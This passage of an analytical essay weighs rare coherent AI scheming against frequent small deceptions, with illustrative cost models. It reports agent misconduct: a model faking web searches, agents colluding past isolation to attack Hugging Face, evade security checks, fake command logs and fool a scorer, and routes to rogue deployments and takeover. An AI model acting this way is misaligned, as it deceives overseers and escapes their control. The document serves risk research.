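Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a severity distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which uses graded scores to estimate the chance that a response exceeds any chosen level of severity. They find the prompts that produce the worst responses, search for similar prompts that produce even worse ones, and repeat. If each of three steps keeps the worst 10%, the last group represents 0.1% of the original prompts. But their severity scores measure the length and repetitiveness of a response, and their prompts come from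 an artificial distribution. Applying the method to deception would require a score for the harm each lie would do.

Williams and colleagues did forecast a form of deception in real use, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, their largest error for that model. Most of their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. These are forecasts of rates, and most cases of calculator hacking probably did little harm.

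All of these methods need examples of the behaviour or a score that shows when a model is close to it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. A model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm should have a much higher probability of catastrophe, even if no test reveals the risk. In the group's experiments, this approach had not yet outperformed the kind of weighted sampling that Angell and colleagues use.

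### Whether minor incidents predict major ones

Because severe deceptions are rare, a developer might count minor ones and assume that the severe ones rise and fall with them. This idea has a long history in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety programmes took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion.

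The safety consultant Fred Manuele later pointed out that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records are lost. He also argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. A well-known example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had treated its improving injury rate as evidence that it was controlling the risk of such disasters, but preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions.

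A developer also can't infer the number of major incidents from the number of minor ones without knowing how heavy the tail is. If severities follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, there are 1,000^α incidents above $1,000 for each one above $1 million. That ratio is about 2,000 at α = 1.1 and 31,600 at α = 1.5, so 10,000 incidents above $1,000 would imply about five above $1 million in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Estimating α requires data on severe incidents, which the sample lacks.

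Minor incidents are more informative when they have the same cause as the severe ones. Suppose an agent conceals 1,000 failed backups a year, and one backup in 500 protects records worth $50 million. If the agent is equally likely to conceal a failure whether or not the records are valuable, about two of the 1,000 involve valuable records. We couldn't estimate that number by counting how often the agent falsely claims to have read a document. The estimate is wrong if the agent lies more often when the stakes are high, or if people check valuable backups more carefully.

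### Scenarios and expert judgment

When data are scarce, analysts can borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with failure records from older automation and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts can choose ε and the heavy-tailed distribution's shape parameter ξ, then revise both as data arrive.

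Suppose an ordinary failure costs $100 on average, a fraction ε = 0.1% of failures are extreme, and the costs of extreme failures follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale of $1 million. The mean cost per failure is then about $2,100 if the shape parameter ξ is 0.5 and about $10,100 if ξ is 0.9. Ordinary failures contribute only about $100 to the mean in either case, so at least 95% of it depends on experts' guesses about extreme failures. New data would correct those guesses slowly, since 10,000 failures would include only about ten extreme ones.

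Borrowed data can't include harms nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues call judging future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar. One exercise specified a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. A scenario about AI deception could be equally specific about which records an agent falsified and who relied on them. This would make the cost easier to estimate than the probability.

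Other researchers ask experts for the whole severity distribution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 broad AI risks, including false information, over three rounds. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the question, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over five years. The catastrophic level covered more than a million deaths or financial losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion. On average, the experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of reaching that level.

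These answers imply a very heavy tail, but the total depends mostly on where catastrophic losses fall within their range, which the experts did not have to say. A 5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, while a 5% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $500 billion. Even if the other 95% were all losses of $10 billion, the maximum for the next level down, they would add only $9.5 billion. An average of 5% could also come from one expert in ten choosing 50% and the other nine choosing zero.

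The main objection to using such estimates as evidence for premise 1 is that they assume a heavy tail. An analyst who adds a generalized Pareto tail to a model, or offers experts an open-ended category for global catastrophe, will find that extreme events matter. Scenarios are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a decision changes when the assumed tail does. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* recommends limiting exposure to extreme events rather than trying to calculate their probability.

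## Rare coherent scheming compared with frequent small deceptions

Minor deceptions help predict severe ones only when both have the same cause. Many researchers expect the worst AI deceptions to have a separate cause, a hidden goal that a system pursues over a long period. If they are right, total harm comes from two classes of event, and a developer could almost eliminate one without affecting the other.

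### The break-even point

Let p₁ be the share of interactions that contain incoherent deception and m₁ its mean severity, and let p₂ and m₂ be the same quantities for coherent scheming. Over N interactions, the expected total harm is

N · (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂)

Scheming contributes more than half of this when

m₂ > m₁ · p₁/p₂

In an invented example, incoherent deception occurs in one of every 1,000 interactions and causes $10 of harm each time, an average of one cent per interaction. Coherent scheming occurs in one of every 100 million interactions. Because scheming is 100,000 times rarer, it contributes as much total harm only if its mean harm is 100,000 times as large, or $1 million. The table shows the results for mean harms below and above $1 million. In every row, incoherent deception adds another $10,000 per million interactions.

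| Mean harm of a scheming event | Expected harm from scheming per million interactions | Scheming's share of the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 9% |
| $1 million | $10,000 | 50% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | 91% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 99.9% |

A company with a million interactions has about a 99% chance of seeing no scheming. It would record about 1,000 small deceptions and might conclude that they were its main problem. That would be true of the harm it had already suffered, but if scheming cost $1 billion on average, small deceptions would make up only 0.1% of the company's expected harm.

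How harmful scheming must be to outweigh frequent small deceptions depends on how often it occurs, which nobody has measured. If scheming occurred in one of every 10 billion interactions, its mean harm would have to exceed $100 million.

### Why scheming might cause most of the harm

The argument that scheming dominates the total harm starts from the claim that an advanced AI system could have a lasting goal that its developers never intended. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) outlines the usual basis for this claim, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This implies that a capable system could have a harmful goal, but not that training is likely to produce one. Hägele and colleagues point out that developers have to train a language model both to pursue goals and to follow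 human intentions, and that it isn't clear which will be more robust.

A system with such a goal would also need a reason to hide it. Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. People would try to stop a system that pursued these openly, so it might do better to deceive them until they could no longer stop it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Ngo and colleagues for full versions of the argument, but notes that the argument usually requires AI to be extremely power-seeking and extremely capable. We might doubt either condition, or expect people to avoid building such a system or to use other AI to resist it.

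The size of the possible harm is easier to defend. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Even if we limit the harm to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, scheming in the example would contribute more harm than everyday deception if it occurred in more than one in 10 quadrillion interactions.

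The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI systems form such goals and how likely their schemes are to succeed. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, compares a scheming AI to an insider threat, because it seems to help an organisation while covertly working against it. He runs Apollo Research, which studies AI scheming, and says such concerns are no longer confined to thought experiments.

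### What agents were after in recorded incidents

Most evidence about agents' motives comes from investigators who read the agents' written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

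According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached, mostly to complete the task or appear to do so. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is stronger evidence against frequent, clumsy power-seeking than against rare, careful scheming, which would be harder to find. The companies could also redact information or leave the study without public notice.

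A much larger incident followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

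The agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret data, so they mainly wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer rather than find answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents.

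Long-term power was not among the listed motives, but the agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since they gathered generally useful resources when they only needed a passing score. Some also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked, and agents near the end of their runs passed on their notes. The incident falls somewhere between the model's two classes, because the goal was local but hundreds of agents planned for it and pursued it for days.

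It is also unclear how covert the attack was. The agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to evade people. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did. METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

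Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far agents' behaviour has moved and isn't a probability. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, and that another change in motives as large as the last could make them try. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its AI development. The July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, so she worries that a later group could give less warning.

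The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a less alarming view of that summer's other major incident, in which agents that AISI was testing acted against real people. Stokel-Walker quotes her in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In the same article, Hobbhahn stresses that agents from several developers keep taking unauthorised routes, although the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Both could be right, since behaviour that comes from the task can still be hard to train away. But if Mitchell's explanation covers most cases, the access people give agents matters more than any hidden goal.

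### Disasters without a hidden goal

The example exaggerates scheming's share of the harm by assuming that incoherent deception always costs $10. Suppose one incoherent deception in 100,000 conceals a failed backup and costs $50 million. The mean severity of incoherent deception rises from $10 to $510, and the break-even point for scheming rises from $1 million to $51 million. Scheming that costs $10 million on average would now contribute about 16% of the expected harm instead of 91%. These accidental disasters would also occur as often as scheming, once in every 100 million interactions, so scheming wouldn't necessarily be the cause of the worst events on record.

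The forecast by Hägele and colleagues that failures will look like industrial accidents gives some support to this objection. They ran each question at least 30 times and measured how consistent a model's errors were. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning had less consistent errors. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

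But these results don't show which class causes more harm. Anthropic explains in a summary of the research that the measure concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur. In the original example, scheming could cause most of the harm even though 99.999% of deceptions were already incoherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that "incoherence" has a technical meaning that differs from the ordinary one. An agent could vary its methods on every attempt and still pursue the same goal.

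A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous even if it is a hot mess. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the study, has proposed that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this rule, a system that became ten times as capable but half as coherent would be five times as effective. But Sohl-Dickstein thinks industrial accidents or misinformation are more likely than a single misaligned AI taking control.

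Defenders of the scheming argument can also reply that inconsistent lies are easier to catch. If an agent falsely reports a working backup at random in one check out of 1,000, two independent checks would both be false only one time in a million. An agent trying to make the backup fail could lie both times. Repeated checks therefore reduce the harm from incoherent deception much more than the harm from scheming, at least when the agent hasn't already done something irreversible. But they would do little against incoherent deception that recurs every time, such as a false claim that training has consistently rewarded.

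### Small harms that accumulate

Large total harm can also come from many smaller events. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. Bales describes a similar process, in which several harms interact and do much more damage together than they would separately.

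Suppose AI causes ten kinds of harm that would each cost $1 billion alone, and each one raises the cost of every other by 20%, compounding. Each then costs $1 billion × 1.2⁹, or about $5.2 billion, and the total is about $52 billion instead of $10 billion. Adding up severities measured separately would miss most of this damage. Because each harm accounts for only a tenth of the total, looking for the worst event wouldn't show that most of the damage comes from the harms making each other worse.

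Bales's main explanation for such interactions is that some harms make society worse at dealing with others. Frequent attacks could use up the money and attention needed for other problems, much as COVID-19 at its peaks left British hospitals little spare capacity. Rising inequality could cause unrest and also protect wealthy people from the damage, giving them less reason to repair it. His example most relevant to deception is a society in which people no longer agree on what is true or which sources to trust.

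A collapse of this kind is hard to attribute to a single event. If we attribute all of it to the final shock, that shock looks enormously severe, even though the next one might have caused the collapse anyway. If we score each earlier deception separately, each looks trivial. Premise 3, that the average deception rate is a poor guide to total harm, would fail here. For example, suppose trust broke down once people encountered 1.01 million deceptions in a year. Over a billion interactions that year, a deception rate of 0.1% would almost certainly stay below the limit, and a rate of 0.102% would almost certainly exceed it.

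However, damage accumulates only if it occurs faster than people repair it. If an AI system causes 1,000 problems a day that each do $10 of damage, and people fix each one within a day, unrepaired damage never exceeds about $10,000. If nobody fixes anything for a year, it reaches $3.65 million. Many everyday deceptions, such as false test reports, are probably closer to the first case, while lost trust may be closer to the second.

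Bales argues only that his scenario is plausible enough to take seriously, not that it is the most probable one. Many of the harms he discusses, such as unemployment and cyberattacks, don't require an AI system to deceive anyone, and much of the disinformation would come from people misusing AI. So even if accumulated harms caused a catastrophe, everyday AI deception might have contributed little to it.

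Accumulated everyday deceptions could also make scheming more dangerous. Bales argues that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already in crisis, because people would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. In the model, this would make the harm from scheming depend partly on the amount of everyday deception. If a case of scheming costs $1 billion on average, the expected harm from scheming is $10 per interaction. If eliminating everyday deception reduced that harm by 1%, for instance because monitors had fewer false reports to sort through, it would save $0.10 per interaction, which is ten times the direct cost of the everyday deceptions.

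### One correlated event or none

The model treats scheming as a random draw in each interaction, but copies of a strategic system could all act together or all wait. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a hidden goal, and that if it does, all its copies take part in one scheme that causes harm H. The expected harm from scheming is then 1% of H, however many people use the model. Everyday deception still costs one cent per interaction, so scheming contributes more only if

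H > $1 × N

For a model with a billion interactions, the break-even point is $1 billion, and for a trillion interactions it is $1 trillion. More use therefore increases the harm from everyday deception relative to the harm from the scheme, unless it also makes the scheme more harmful. Premise 4, that scale matters mainly because it produces more extreme events, would be false for this kind of scheming, because a larger deployment doesn't produce additional schemes. Scale would matter because it affects how much the copies could do together.

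The Hugging Face attack shows how strong the dependence can be. According to METR, about 20% of the agents on the message board had joined before one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and more than 90% eventually did. An analyst who counted 700 independent attacks would greatly overestimate how often such attacks begin. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) warns that if companies automate AI research, they will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than this one. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, thinks there is about a 50% chance that this automation will happen by the end of 2028.

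As with a flaw shared by many copies, correlation leaves the expected total harm unchanged if the average chance and harm stay the same, but it makes a clean record less informative. If scheming occurred independently at random, at an average rate of once in 100 million interactions, 300 million interactions would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If every copy would scheme only when the same opportunity arose, the record would stay clean until then.

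Dependence may also make a scheme easier to stop. In the July incident, one agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and METR found that the first agent then decided against it. Activity on the board fell sharply after many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. A company that found a hidden goal in one copy could suspend every copy, unless they had already spread beyond its control.

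### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Comparing expected harms can also give too much weight to guesses. Suppose someone claims that each interaction has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of starting a scheme that costs $100 trillion. The expected harm is ten cents per interaction, ten times that of everyday deception. But nobody could test the claimed rate by observing interactions. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was no higher than claimed would take about 3 quadrillion interactions without a scheme, or more than 8,000 years at a billion interactions a day.

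The same reasoning could support opposite policies. Someone might claim that extra monitoring has a tiny chance of delaying a medicine at a cost of $100 trillion, and conclude that companies should monitor less. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. It arises even when the harm has a limit, unlike the infinite expected harm that some Pareto distributions produce. Kasirzadeh notes that the data for estimating unprecedented AI risks are scarce or unreliable.

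Defenders of the scheming argument can reply that they consider the chance of scheming substantial, not an arbitrary tiny number, and that they can break it into parts they can estimate separately and revise with evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden long-term goal, a 10% chance of acting on it if it does, and a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it acts. The chance of a successful scheme is then one in 100,000, and if the harm would be $100 trillion, the expected cost is $1 billion. Everyday deception would cost the same over 100 billion interactions, at an average of one cent each.

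METR found that agents in early 2026 couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust, which supports assuming a low chance of success for that period. But it expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months. If the chance of success rose from 0.1% to 1%, the expected harm from scheming would rise to $10 billion, ten times that of everyday deception. If better tests then lowered the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.1%, the expected harm from scheming would fall to $100 million, a tenth that of everyday deception.
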